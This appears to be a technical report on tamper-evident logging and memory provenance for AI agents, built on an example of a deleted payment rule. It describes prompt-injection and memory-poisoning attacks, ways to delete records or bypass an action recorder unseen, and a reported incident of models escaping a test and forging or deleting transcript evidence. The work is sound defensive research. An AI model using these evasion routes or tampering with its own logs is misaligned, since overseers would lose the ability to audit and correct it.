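Two systems from 2026 apply these methods to the actions of AI agents. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, which runs on a user's own computer and records each agent action in a Merkle log. At 10,000 entries, its inclusion proofs are 448 bytes, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. PunkGo stops an agent from changing the log through the normal interface, but someone with full control of the computer can still edit the stored entries and build a new tree. Zhang says defending against this would require special hardware and roots stored elsewhere. PunkGo does not yet compare its roots with outside copies.

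NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) seals the record of each agent session with a signature, a timestamp from an outside service and an entry in a Merkle log. In the paper's tests, the verification software rejected all three kinds of tampering tried. But whoever holds the signing key can sign a record that is false from the start, and no later check will reveal it. A log also can't expose the loss of a record that never entered it. For example, the certification authority Certainly found during an annual audit that its overloaded logging software had left 5,868 certificates without some or all of their expected audit entries.

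Seyedkazemi Ardebili also read the documentation of eleven commercial and open-source tools for tracing what agents do, and found that none offered cryptographic protection against tampering with stored traces. A firm that uses such a tool to investigate a missing memory would have to trust whoever administers the database.

### What the verifier must hold

To detect the removal of record 4, a verifier needs a checkpoint (the number of entries and the root) from after the owner dictated the rule. If the operator signs its checkpoints, the verifier also needs the operator's public key, from a source the attacker can't alter. This data fits in a text message. Both the data and the software that makes the comparison must be outside the attacker's control, because an attacker could change the software to report success.

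The verifier also has to compare the log with the memory store. The assistant relies on the store, so an attacker might leave the six-entry log intact and delete record 4 from the store. The verifier can work out from the log which records should be present, allowing for authorized changes and deletions, and check that each one is there with the right fingerprint.

### How often to check

If a record stays missing, the next check will reveal it, however late it runs. An attacker who restores the record is harder to catch. They could remove record 4 at noon, let the assistant pay the forged invoice at 12:05 and put the record back at 12:10. The log and the store would then match, and a nightly check would find nothing. As with the test searches, the firm should run the check just before each payment, when the assistant loads its rules. It could also save a fingerprint of the loaded rules with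 each payment record, so that an investigator could later see that the assistant had been working from five records.

Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors can save effort by checking a random selection of roots, since an operator that tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught. This works less well against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If auditors check one root in ten, a single brief change goes undetected 90% of the time, while the chance that 44 separate changes all go undetected is only about 1%.

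Checks also have to cover records that nobody is using. Stradling (April 2026), in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair*, reported a damaged index in a log run by Sectigo, another certification authority. The probable cause was an outage that had ended about six days before anyone found the damage. Nobody had requested the affected block of 256 entries during those six days, and record 4 could easily go unread for longer.

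### Getting the record back

Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires a medium that can't be erased, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Nobody can turn a fingerprint back into text, so a firm that has only (6, e27d) knows that a record is missing but can't recover the rule.

Repair can be quick when a copy exists. *Oak 2022*, an incident report on a Let's Encrypt log, describes how engineers retrieved correct data for all 370 corrupted entries from a mirror that Google maintained. But the copy has to match the fingerprint in the tree. In 2021 a hardware fault or a cosmic ray flipped one bit of a fingerprint in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. Cert Spotter raised an alarm because the root it computed from 65,569,149 entries did not match the signed one. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*,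 found the cause by flipping each bit of the correct fingerprint in turn until the result matched the tree. The certificate itself was intact, but the operator had already signed a root based on the wrong fingerprint, and nobody could construct a certificate to match it. The log had to close, but websites were unaffected because browsers require receipts from several logs.

The firm should therefore keep full copies of its standing rules outside the assistant's reach for as long as the rules apply. Certificate logs are a poor model here because operators shut them down after the certificates expire, whereas record 4 has no expiry date. For example, McPherrin (2026) announced in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* the closure of logs for certificates that had expired in 2025.

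A copy doesn't have to come from a trusted source, because the software can check it against the fingerprint. If a former employee finds record 4 in an old export, the software can hash the text, combine it with record 3's fingerprint and see whether the result is d6e8. The wording has to be identical, including the punctuation. An owner who remembers only the gist of the rule can't confirm it this way and will have to dictate it again as a new record.

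## Signed memories with recorded origins: MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou (2026) designed MemLineage, a memory system for AI agents, to stop hostile text in an agent's memory from later justifying a payment or another risky action. It combines a Merkle log with a signature on every memory and a list of the earlier memories behind it. The log alone can show that record 4 existed and has not changed, but MemLineage also records whether the owner dictated it or the assistant inferred it from a stranger's email.

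Signatures alone can't show where a memory's content came from. If the assistant reads a fraudster's email and saves a summary, the assistant did write that summary, so the signature is genuine, but the signature doesn't record that the content came from the email.

### What an entry records

| Field | Value for record 4 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number |
| Content | The text of the rule, encrypted if the firm wishes |
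| Writer | The user (other entries may come from an agent, a tool or an external source) |
| Source hash | Fingerprint of the original data behind the entry |
| Context hash | Fingerprint of the prompt at the time of writing |
| Trust level | 0, trusted |
| Parents and weights | None, because the owner dictated the rule |
| Time and nonce | When the software saved the entry, plus 16 random bytes |
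| Signature | Covers all the other fields |

The other trust levels are 1 for memories derived from trusted material, 2 for memories derived from untrusted material, and 3 for external text. Each writer has a private key, which the host (the program that runs the agent) may hold for the writer. Someone who edits the store can't relabel an external note as trusted without invalidating its signature.

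### How distrust spreads

When the agent writes a new memory, the software lists the entries that the model had just retrieved as possible parents. It gives each parent *p* of the new memory *c* a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1 for its influence. The new memory then takes the worst trust level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

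Suppose the assistant writes a note about Halden after retrieving record 5 (level 0) and a saved outside email (level 3). If the threshold is 0.3 and the email's weight is 0.5, the note gets level 3. If the email's weight is 0.2, the note counts as trusted.

The simplest way to set weights is to give every retrieved entry a 1. A second language model can judge influence more finely, but its estimates may shrink along a chain of summaries. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link's weight is 30% lower than the one before, the fifth has a weight of about 0.22. That is below a threshold of 0.3, so the system loses the connection to the email. Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust persists through any number of steps as long as every link stays above the threshold.

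### Checks on reading and acting

Before a retrieved entry reaches the model, the software verifies the entry's signature and its place in the log, and drops the entry if either check fails. It then looks up the entry's trust level and puts the text inside a tag that states that level.

A gate reads these tags when the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as a bank transfer. It finds the memories that match the action's details and uses the lowest trust level among them. The firm can also specify which sources may supply each detail. For example, it might allow a payment's recipient to come from a trusted bill or a new user request, but not from an external to-do item. The gate can allow the action, refuse it or ask the user. It can also remove the untrusted memories from the prompt and have the agent try again, or replace a suspicious detail with one from a trusted source.

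### How tombstones work

Each saved memory adds a leaf to the log. The leaf is the SHA-256 hash of the entry's identifier and signature. To delete a memory, the host adds a second leaf, a tombstone, which starts with "ts:" and gives the deleted entry's identifier and the reason for the deletion. The original leaf stays in the log, so an inclusion proof for it still works. Ouyang and Hou conclude that an adversary can't secretly delete inconvenient entries, because any deletion is itself a signed event that can be proved from the log.

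This applies to deletions that go through the host. Someone who deletes a record by editing the store directly won't add a tombstone, so the deletion goes unnoticed until the store is compared with the log.

The rules for authorized deletions are also incomplete. Ouyang and Hou say that the host writes the tombstone, but not who may request it or whose key signs it. If a prompt injection causes the assistant to request the deletion of record 4, the host could write a valid tombstone with a reason the attacker supplied. A better rule would let only the writer of a record delete it. The user wrote record 4, so the host would need the user's signature, made with a key on the user's phone so that the host can't sign alone.

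A smaller problem is matching a tombstone to its original leaf. The leaf depends on the entry's signature, but the tombstone refers to the entry only by its identifier. If the store discards the whole entry, an auditor can no longer compute which leaf the tombstone refers to. Including the leaf's position in the tombstone would fix this.

An attacker could also restore a deleted entry from a backup. The old entry still has a valid signature and a leaf in the log, and the read checks don't look for tombstones. For example, if the owner had saved "Halden needs no phone check" and then deleted it, an attacker could put it back. *MMLA* (2026), a design for a learning system with memory, acknowledges that its own receipts have the same limit, because an intact old row passes verification when someone replays it.

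*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. The software writes a tombstone for each fact before deleting anything, and stops if two deletions assign the fact to different memories. Every component that holds a copy then erases it, and the software searches the underlying tables again to confirm the copies are gone. This is good evidence that a deletion happened, but not that the right person wanted it.

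Tombstones also accumulate. *MMLA* proves that a system with a fixed amount of storage can't keep track of every possible history of deletions forever. With *n* records, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of deletions, but *B* bits of storage have only 2ᴮ states, so once *n* exceeds *B*, at least two different histories must share the same state. A firm therefore has to limit the number of records, discard tombstones after a set period or keep them in an outside ledger.

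### Three attacks, all injections

Ouyang and Hou tested three attacks. In the first, an outsider plants entries that appear when a query contains a trigger phrase. In the second, poisoned records of past tasks arrive through a channel that the agent accepts, so they get a valid signature. In the third, the agent summarizes hostile external text and saves the result as its own memory.

| Defence | Planted trigger | Poisoned experience | Summarized hostile text |
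|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures and log | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Each result comes from a fixed script with no language model, so the table shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often real attacks would succeed.

Tests with live models were small. In one, a model summarized an external document in one session and used the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. Neither did so with MemLineage. On six banking tasks with an agent set up to trust tool output, the attacker succeeded in all six without MemLineage and in none with it. The agent completed two of the six legitimate tasks when bad transfers were simply refused, and four when the attacker's details were replaced with trusted ones. The checks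 take about 0.7 milliseconds for eight retrieved entries.

All three attacks add something to memory. In a further test, called "parent omission", the agent also adds a hostile entry but leaves an untrusted parent out of the entry's list of parents. That attack succeeded under the default settings. A stricter setting blocked it by refusing any sensitive action based on a memory without parents, which would also stop the assistant from paying an invoice based on record 3 alone. Ouyang and Hou did not test the deletion of a legitimate memory, so only the design supports the claim about tombstones.

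### Record 4 under MemLineage

Suppose an insider deletes record 4 from the store and leaves the log alone. When the forged Halden invoice arrives, the assistant searches its memory, and every record it retrieves passes every check. The checks apply only to records the search returned, so they can't reveal that a record was deleted or that other notes crowded it out of the results.

To find the deletion, an auditor would have to compare the store with the log and look for leaves with neither a live entry nor a tombstone. MemLineage stores most of the data needed for this check, but Ouyang and Hou don't describe one. The leftover leaf wouldn't reveal the text of the rule, but the timestamps on records 3 and 5 would show roughly when the owner dictated it.

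The read checks can cause an omission. If the insider changes one character of record 4, its signature no longer matches, so the software drops the record and logs an audit event. But the assistant carries on with the other five records and may pay the invoice before anyone reads the log. When a standing rule fails verification, the software should stop payments until someone has investigated.

Removing untrusted memories and retrying carries a similar risk. If the assistant had merged record 4 with an outside email about Halden, the merged record would inherit the email's trust level. The gate could then remove the merged record from the prompt, and the assistant would retry the payment without the rule.

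MemLineage might still stop the forged payment, because the new account number comes from an email. If the firm accepts account numbers only from its signed contracts, the gate can refuse the transfer whether or not record 4 exists. But if the firm treats every emailed invoice as a trusted bill, the payment goes through. In the banking tests, Ouyang and Hou took the trusted bill details from the benchmark's correct answers. A real firm would need its own reliable source, such as invoice data from its bank.

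The gate examines the memories that support an action, but record 4 forbids one, so deleting that record leaves the payment with all the support it had before. Firms can avoid this by requiring positive evidence. In Lin and colleagues' Proof-of-Execution Memory, an agent may skip a check as already done only if trusted software has issued a receipt for it. If the payment tool itself required a receipt for the phone call to Halden, deleting record 4 would not release the money.

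### When a summary cites a missing parent

Derivation links can also reveal a missing record. Suppose the assistant used records 4 and 5 to write record 7, a short guide to dealing with Halden. Record 7 lists both as parents, and its signature covers that list. If someone deletes record 4, record 7 still points to it. Software that follows the link finds no record there, but the link contains the missing record's identifier, which an auditor couldn't get from a leftover leaf alone. Record 7 may also preserve the substance of the rule.

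This works only if the deleted record has descendants. The assistant rarely needs record 4, so it may never have written anything based on it. An attacker could also delete record 7, but that might leave a broken link in a later summary. The more often the assistant has used a record, the harder it is to remove without a trace, so rules about rare events get the least protection.

Ouyang and Hou don't say what the software should do about a missing parent. Lin and colleagues describe one approach in Zep Agent Skills, a system that compiles reusable procedures from past runs. If someone deletes a run that a procedure cites, the system removes the procedure from search until it has been repaired. That is sensible when the procedure says how to make a payment, but if it says when not to make one, someone could hide the rule by deleting a run it cites.

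### Five conditions for governing memory

Lin and colleagues propose five formal conditions for a well-governed memory and a separate requirement that the memory be useful. These criteria can be tested against two omissions, one that empties the store and one that removes only record 4.

| Condition | What it requires | Empty store | Only record 4 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write authorization | Every stored entry has an authenticated writer who was allowed to write it | Passes | Passes |
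| Provenance visibility | Auditors can trace every stored entry to its origins | Passes | Passes |
| Principal-scoped retrieval | A search returns only entries that the requester may see | Passes | Passes |
| Rollbackability | The system can restore each retained earlier state, subject to current erasures | Passes if good copies survive | Passes if good copies survive |
| Verified forgetting | Tests recover deleted content no more than a set fraction of the time | Passes | Passes |
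| Usefulness | The agent reaches a minimum score on tasks that need memory | Fails | May pass |

The first two conditions begin "for every entry *m* in the store *M*", so an empty store satisfies them. If they hold for six records, they also hold for any five of those six. The third condition sets an upper limit on what a search may return, so a search that returns nothing complies. A summary with a missing parent can satisfy the provenance condition, which requires a record of the parent but not that the parent still exist. Verified forgetting becomes easier to satisfy as more records disappear.

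Rollbackability is more helpful because it refers to the past. For each retained recovery point *t*₀, it requires

*L*(rollback(*M*, *t*₀)) = *P*(*L*(*M* at *t*₀))

Here *L* is the memory available to the agent, and *P* applies all current deletions and access rules to the old version. If a copy from last week contains record 4, restoring that copy should bring the rule back. But the condition only covers the ability to restore, and doesn't show when a restore is needed. It also doesn't cover record 4 if the oldest surviving copy was made after the attack.

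*P* is meant to keep a restored backup from reviving lawfully erased data, but it can also keep the firm from recovering a record that an attacker deleted. If the attacker obtained a regular tombstone for record 4, the system would treat the deletion as a current decision and remove the rule again during the restore. Before it could recover the rule, the firm would have to establish that the tombstone was fraudulent and cancel it.

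The usefulness requirement detects an emptied store. An evaluator chooses tasks that depend on memory and sets a minimum score higher than the agent gets with its memory switched off. An agent with an empty store scores as if its memory were off, so it fails.

One missing record is much harder to catch. If a record matters in a fraction *p* of the tasks, losing it can lower the average success rate by at most *p*. Suppose the evaluator requires 90% success on 200 purchasing tasks, one of which involves a suspicious Halden invoice. If losing a record makes an assistant fail that task, it passes 191 tasks instead of 192. Its score falls from 96% to 95.5%, and it still qualifies. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting successful reads and writes separately, which helps, but those figures are also averages.

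The firm would learn more from a pass-or-fail test for each critical rule. It could also weigh errors by their cost. Lin and colleagues mention counterfactual memory regret, which compares an agent's losses on the same task with clean and altered memories. Measured in euros, the regret from omitting record 4 would be €4,150 on this one invoice.

### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

A log that keeps every record permanently can be a problem when someone has a right to have their data erased. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". Exceptions apply, for example, when a company needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim.

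Record 4 names a company but no individual, so the right to erasure would not normally apply to it. Problems arise when a memory mixes a rule with personal details, or when the log itself contains such details. A tombstone should therefore hold only a random identifier, a date, a code for the reason, and a reference to whoever authorized the deletion. A free-text reason, such as "former bookkeeper asked us to remove her illness", would put the erased information back into the log.

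In the simple hash chain described earlier, anyone with two neighbouring fingerprints can test guesses about the record between them. If the record is a short phrase plus a phone number, a computer can try every number. MemLineage's leaves are safer because each depends on a signature over 16 random bytes. Once the software has deleted the signature and those bytes, nobody can test a guess against the leaf. MemLineage's source hashes are weaker, because a surviving summary may contain a plain hash of the deleted message it came from, which could let someone confirm a guess about that message.

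European regulators have addressed a similar conflict for blockchains, which are append-only logs shared among many computers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) on 7 July. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the guidelines treat a hash without a secret key or added random data as generally insufficient protection, and accept that destroying an encryption key can make data unreadable, but only until someone breaks the encryption. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a law firm's commentary, criticizes the guidelines for not explaining when hashing or encryption makes data truly anonymous. A private memory log isn't a blockchain, but a firm that wants to keep one permanently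 faces the same uncertainty, so its safest course is to keep personal data out of the log.

### How a lawful deletion can remove most of a memory

Destroying keys allows a firm to erase data from backups that it can't rewrite. LinEra, the encryption system from *Forget the Lineage*, extends this to derived memories by building the key for each memory *d* from its parents' keys:

*k*(*d*) = HKDF(*k*(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ *k*(*pₘ*) ‖ *F*(*S*, *d*))

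HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, ‖ joins values end to end, and *F* computes a value for each memory from a secret state *S*. To forget a message, the software changes *S* so that nobody can again compute the message's key or any key derived from it.

The reach is deliberately wide because a model can copy a secret from one memory into others. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, wrote memories of ten long conversations that contained 71 planted secrets. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with all the files and current keys could recover information about 70 of the secrets. Giving each memory an independent key lowered that number only to 67, because the model had copied the secrets into summaries, while LinEra lowered it to zero.

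To achieve this, LinEra counts everything the model had in view as a parent, whether or not the model used it. If a memory depends on *f* original messages and a user forgets a random fraction *p* of all messages, the chance of losing that memory is about

1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*

Each memory depended on an average of 181.5 messages when the model summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but on an average of 3.8 when it wrote memories from four messages at a time. The table shows the effect of forgetting 1% of the messages.

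| | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Derived memories erased | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after writing lost memories again | 27.9 | 31.8 |

The right-hand column shows how an average can hide losses. About 160 of the 4,172 memories the model had written disappeared, and record 4 could have been among them. Yet the score fell by only 1.1 points, which could easily be mistaken for noise because the statistical uncertainty was about 0.9 points.

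The researchers also connected LinEra to Mem0, which shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts memories. After a user had the system forget two of six messages, only one of 11 memories survived. In a run with 60 messages, three of 130 memories survived. Without LinEra, Mem0 deleted too little, because its history database kept the text of deleted memories. That copy defeats a privacy request, but it would let the firm recover record 4 after an attack.

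With LinEra, a malicious deletion would be as permanent as a lawful one, and old backups could not restore the memory. The lists of parents stay readable, so an investigator could see that a memory had existed and how many others depended on it, but not its contents. The software can find all the dependent memories before it destroys a key, so it could list them for the owner during a waiting period like the one suggested earlier. The law limits how long a firm can delay, however.

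An outsider might use the right to erasure as an attack. A fraudster could email the firm and later demand the deletion of their personal data. If the assistant had the email in its context when it extracted the phone-check rule from a conversation with the owner, honouring the request would also delete the rule. The owner's original message would survive, but in a system like Mem0 the assistant searches only the extracted memories, so it would not find the rule there.

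Redaction removes less unrelated information. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, found that deleting only the original text left a secret recoverable from summaries in about 20% of cases. Replacing the secret with "[REDACTED]" in every copy reduced this to zero and left the surrounding text in place. But their test detected only exact strings, so it would have missed a paraphrase, and the deletion experiments used only 50 conversation histories. For the purchasing firm, the simplest precaution is to store each standing rule as its own record, in the owner's words, so that erasing something else never requires erasing the rule.

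## Events that never reach the log: Agent Flight Recorder

MemLineage logs memories, while Agent Flight Recorder logs actions, such as reading a file, making a payment or asking another agent for help. Deleting a memory is also an action, so a full log of actions would show who removed record 4 and when. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a design for disputes in which the company that runs an agent might want to rewrite its own logs. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives all of them.

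### What the recorder stores

The recorder intercepts each tool call and saves an event with eight parts:

| Part | Content for the payment to Halden |
|---|---|
| Intent | The payment that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that the software checked, and the verdicts |
| Human approval | None |
| Execution | The exact order sent to the bank |
| Effects | The bank's confirmation |
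| Context provenance | Fingerprints of the memories and documents that the model had retrieved |
| Code provenance | Versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | None, because no other agent asked for the payment |

A hash chain links the events. After a set number of them, such as 100, the recorder builds a Merkle tree and combines its root *M* with the result for the previous batch:

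*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

It then publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, which neither side in a dispute controls. The events themselves stay private.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes. An event that closes a batch can take about 30 milliseconds. At the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 costs $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. An assistant that makes 50 calls a day would take two days to fill a batch, and an intruder could rewrite the unanchored events in the meantime. A small firm should therefore also close batches at fixed times.

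To test the recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone missed changes to the final event. With Merkle batches, the recorder detected every change, and with anchoring it also detected a second, inconsistent version of the log. There were no false alarms. But they only tested tampering with events that were already in the log.

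### Six calls, five entries

Suppose the forged Halden invoice contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant makes six tool calls:

| Tool call | Entry in the recorder's log |
|---|---|
| Open the email with the invoice | 1 |
| Delete the file that holds record 4 | – |
| Search the memory store for Halden | 2 |
| Check the quarterly budget | 3 |
| Pay €4,150 | 4 |
| Add the payment to Friday's list | 5 |

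The assistant deletes the file through a command line that isn't connected to the recorder, so the recorder links the memory search directly to the opening of the email. All five fingerprints are correct, and the root on the blockchain matches them. Removing an entry from a finished chain would break the next link, but the deletion was never recorded, so no link depends on it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that no check of the log, however thorough, can detect a call that was never logged. The signed entries and the published checkpoint are identical whether the assistant made five calls or six, so any test that uses only them must give the same answer in both cases.

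Entries can also disappear without an attacker. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, a service that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may run. Oathpost normally saves a decision to disk before announcing it. In a control experiment, Shaw let the database confirm entries before they were on disk, and then crashed it. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had received vanished from the log, and every chain still verified.

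### Defining completeness

Several proposals define completeness formally, but the five-entry log would count as complete under most of the definitions. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, hosts a draft on recording an AI system's refusals (IETF, 2026). The draft requires every logged attempt to have exactly one outcome. The five-entry log meets this requirement because it contains neither an attempt nor an outcome for the deletion.

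PunkGo, Zhang's recording system for personal computers, must log every action that passes the permission check and fits the agent's budget. In a test of this rule, PunkGo logged all 15 permitted actions and refused five forbidden ones without logging them. An attacker could therefore try to delete a record and fail without the attempt appearing in the log.

Shaw's definition starts from what the client heard. If a client received decision *e*, and *C* is the log, then

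|{*x* ∈ *C* : *x* = *e*}| = 1

The log must contain that decision exactly once, with the same outcome that the client received. Other conditions rule out duplicate entries and entries for requests that nobody sent. Shaw found no violations in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, nearly all of them with an injected crash, freeze or other fault. But the definition doesn't cover deleting a file through an unconnected command line, because that involves no request to Oathpost.

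*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) gives a stricter definition. A log is complete "by construction" if no path through the software lets a designated action take effect before the log has saved its entry. The command line is such a path, so the purchasing assistant's log does not meet this definition. An inspector has to examine the software to find this out, because the log looks the same whether or not such a path exists.

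### Numbering calls at the gateway

A gateway is software that passes an agent's requests to its tools. If it numbers each call and the recorder receives calls 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the second call is missing. The numbers have to come from the gateway because Agent Flight Recorder's own counter counts only the events that reach it, so a lost event leaves no gap.

The firm has to route every tool through the gateway and trust it to number every call. A counter reveals events lost between the gateway and the recorder, but not a deletion that bypassed both. Theodoro (2026) measured the difference in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* by simulating losses in recorded agent sessions. A range calculated from the gaps contained the true number of actions in 94% of trials when records disappeared one at a time, but in 0.2% when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway.

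A missing event is also harder to detect at the end of a sequence. If the last of six events is missing, events 1 to 5 look complete until the gateway reports its total. Crashes can cause false alarms, because a gateway may assign a number and fail before it forwards the call. A retry with a new number can also make one payment look like two. Oathpost's client avoids this by using the same key for every attempt at a call, so the service recognizes the repeat.

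### Receipts from the service that was called

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the receiving service keep the evidence. In Figuera's Sello protocol, the service signs a receipt for each call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. This takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, excluding the delay of sending the receipt to the log. A hosted memory store could issue such a receipt for a deletion that the firm's own recorder had missed.

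The owner has to trust the service to issue receipts and protect its signing key. Deleting a file on the firm's own computer involves no outside service, so it produces no receipt. Figuera also writes that no services had adopted Sello in 2026. Even with wide adoption, a log operator could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten would verify. To catch this, the owner could download the whole log or have services send receipts to several logs.

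Figuera recommends that services submit receipts in the background. A crash before submission would then leave a genuine call without a receipt. Sello treats receipts as one event if they have the same service, authorization token, action, input, output and time to the second. A retry two seconds later would count as a second action, while two genuine but identical calls in the same second would count as one.

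### Pairing requests with outcomes

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format in which every tool response identifies the call it answers. A call without a response, or a response without a call, points to a missing entry. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the software must write an entry before any payment or other change to outside data. Sharif submitted the draft to the IETF as an individual, and it is not an adopted standard.

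This method depends on whatever writes the two entries. Sharif lets agents at the lowest trust levels log their own actions and recommends an independent recorder for agents at higher levels. Pairing can't reveal a call when both entries are missing, as in the Halden example.

Crashes and delays leave many unmatched entries. In Shaw's fault tests, 287 requests had a logged decision although the client never got an answer. Another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. Under the strict setting, a client that gets no answer in time doesn't run the call, so a logged decision doesn't prove that the call ran. In separate tests with a slow service, 65 calls were logged twice, once by the client after it gave up waiting and once by the service.

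Sharif requires the agent to add a recovery entry after a crash to document the gap. An attacker could exploit this by crashing the recorder and then deleting record 4, so that the recovery entry seems to explain why the log is missing events. The firm should compare the memory store with an earlier copy whenever a recovery entry appears.

### Regular "still running" entries

A recorder or service can also send a signed message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds to show that it is working. Figuera suggests having a chosen group of services send heartbeats, but hasn't built this. Agent Flight Recorder's anchors could serve as slower heartbeats. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an outsider check whether the anchors appear on schedule, because an operator could delay them.

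The firm has to trust the sender and assign someone to respond when heartbeats stop. A missing heartbeat can show that a recorder has stopped, but the recorder in the Halden example worked throughout, so every heartbeat would have arrived. Including the gateway's running total in each message would help expose events lost at the end of a sequence, but not calls that bypass the gateway.

Ordinary interruptions also stop heartbeats. In Theodoro's live experiment, the laptop went to sleep six times during the runs, and each time coincided with a seriously disrupted run. An assistant on an office laptop would raise an alarm whenever someone closed the lid. Retries are less of a problem if each heartbeat has a number, because the receiver can discard repeats.

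### Comparing logs kept by separate parties

*Auditable Claims* cites an experiment that tested 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log outside that software flagged all 28. The firm could likewise compare its recorder's log with the bank's statement and with the computer's own record of file changes, which would show the deletion of record 4.

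Two incomplete logs can also indicate how many actions both missed. The method, capture-recapture, is best known from counting wildlife. If the logs lose entries independently, then

missing from both ≈ (only in log A × only in log B) / in both

Suppose 20 actions appear only in log A, 15 only in log B and 60 in both. The estimate is 20 × 15 / 60 = 5 missing actions, for a total of 100.

Theodoro tested this in 300 runs while shutting down and restarting the software that forwarded the logs. One source combined two telemetry logs, which record calls as they happen, and the other was the final state of the data. After Theodoro excluded 23 runs that broke the experiment's rules, the 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of the remaining 277. With the two telemetry logs alone, the range contained the true number in only 10 runs, because the same outages affected both logs. Giving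 logs separate names therefore doesn't make them independent if they share a server or a network connection.

The method estimates a count of actions but doesn't identify the missing one. The median range was 32 actions wide, in runs of 316 to 353 actions, so a single suppressed deletion would be too small to detect. The method also assumes that the logs lose actions more or less at random, whereas an attacker chooses which one to hide. In simulations, Theodoro made losses 20% more common among actions that the final state couldn't show. The success rate fell from about 95% to 19%, and nothing in the result indicated the drop.

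Retries can distort the estimate by writing the same line twice. When 5% of lines were duplicated in all the logs, the success rate was 9%. For a small firm, matching individual entries by a shared identifier is more useful. Crashes and retries will still leave some entries in only one log, and someone has to investigate those entries.

### Where to place the recorder

NovaFabric, the system that seals records of whole agent sessions, captures events through hooks in the agent's process or through a proxy. Seyedkazemi Ardebili requires that recording never stall the agent, so NovaFabric drops or summarizes events if the collecting software is unreachable or local storage fills up. Users have to trust that the hooks and collectors don't drop events selectively. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric captured every expected model call and every call through the Model Context Protocol, but its overall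 completeness score was only 0.652 because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of event.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes putting the recorder outside the environment that the agents can influence. One reason is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an internal security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that agents had tried to forge, edit or delete evidence in transcripts. In Brömme's design, a separate controller numbers and links events before anchoring them. The design depends on trusting this controller, because a compromised one could suppress an event and anchor a harmless substitute.

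Brömme has not tested the design. It selects events by risk and immediately anchors only those with a high impact. A firm would have to classify changes to standing rules as high-impact, even though deleting a small text file may look routine. Brömme notes that software can check for missing events only where an independent source defines which events to expect.

Zhang trusts the hardware and PunkGo, which runs separately from the agent, but not the agent. However, PunkGo relies on the agent to report its own actions after carrying them out, and it checks the form of each report but not its truth. If the agent deletes a file and doesn't report it, the log has no entry for the deletion, so PunkGo's guarantee of completeness is much weaker than it sounds.

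Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which code it runs. This would show that nobody had altered the gateway, but the firm would still have to block every other route to its files.

Oathpost's rule of saving the entry first demands the most of the recorder. On Shaw's laptop, Oathpost handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer, far more than a purchasing assistant needs. Under this rule, a broken log stops the agent's work, which an attacker could exploit to block payments. Oathpost's default setting instead lets a call proceed when the service is unavailable, and the client saves a marker for the gap. The firm could use the strict setting for payments and changes to standing rules, where a delay does little harm, and the default for the rest.

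### From a log of actions to a memory store

Many changes to a memory store are not tool calls. A memory library may merge two records, or a cleanup job may delete old ones, without any request from the agent. A recorder at the tool gateway would miss these changes, so the store's own software should log them. Five operations matter:

| Operation | What the entry should contain | If the entry is missing |
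|---|---|---|
| Write | Identifier, fingerprint of the text, writer | Someone can later remove the record without leaving a gap |
| Update | Fingerprints of the old and new text | A legitimate edit looks like tampering |
| Merge | Identifiers of all the original records, fingerprint of the result | The originals seem to have vanished, and the new record has no known origin |
| Delete | Identifier, and who requested the deletion | A comparison with the store reveals the loss but not who caused it |
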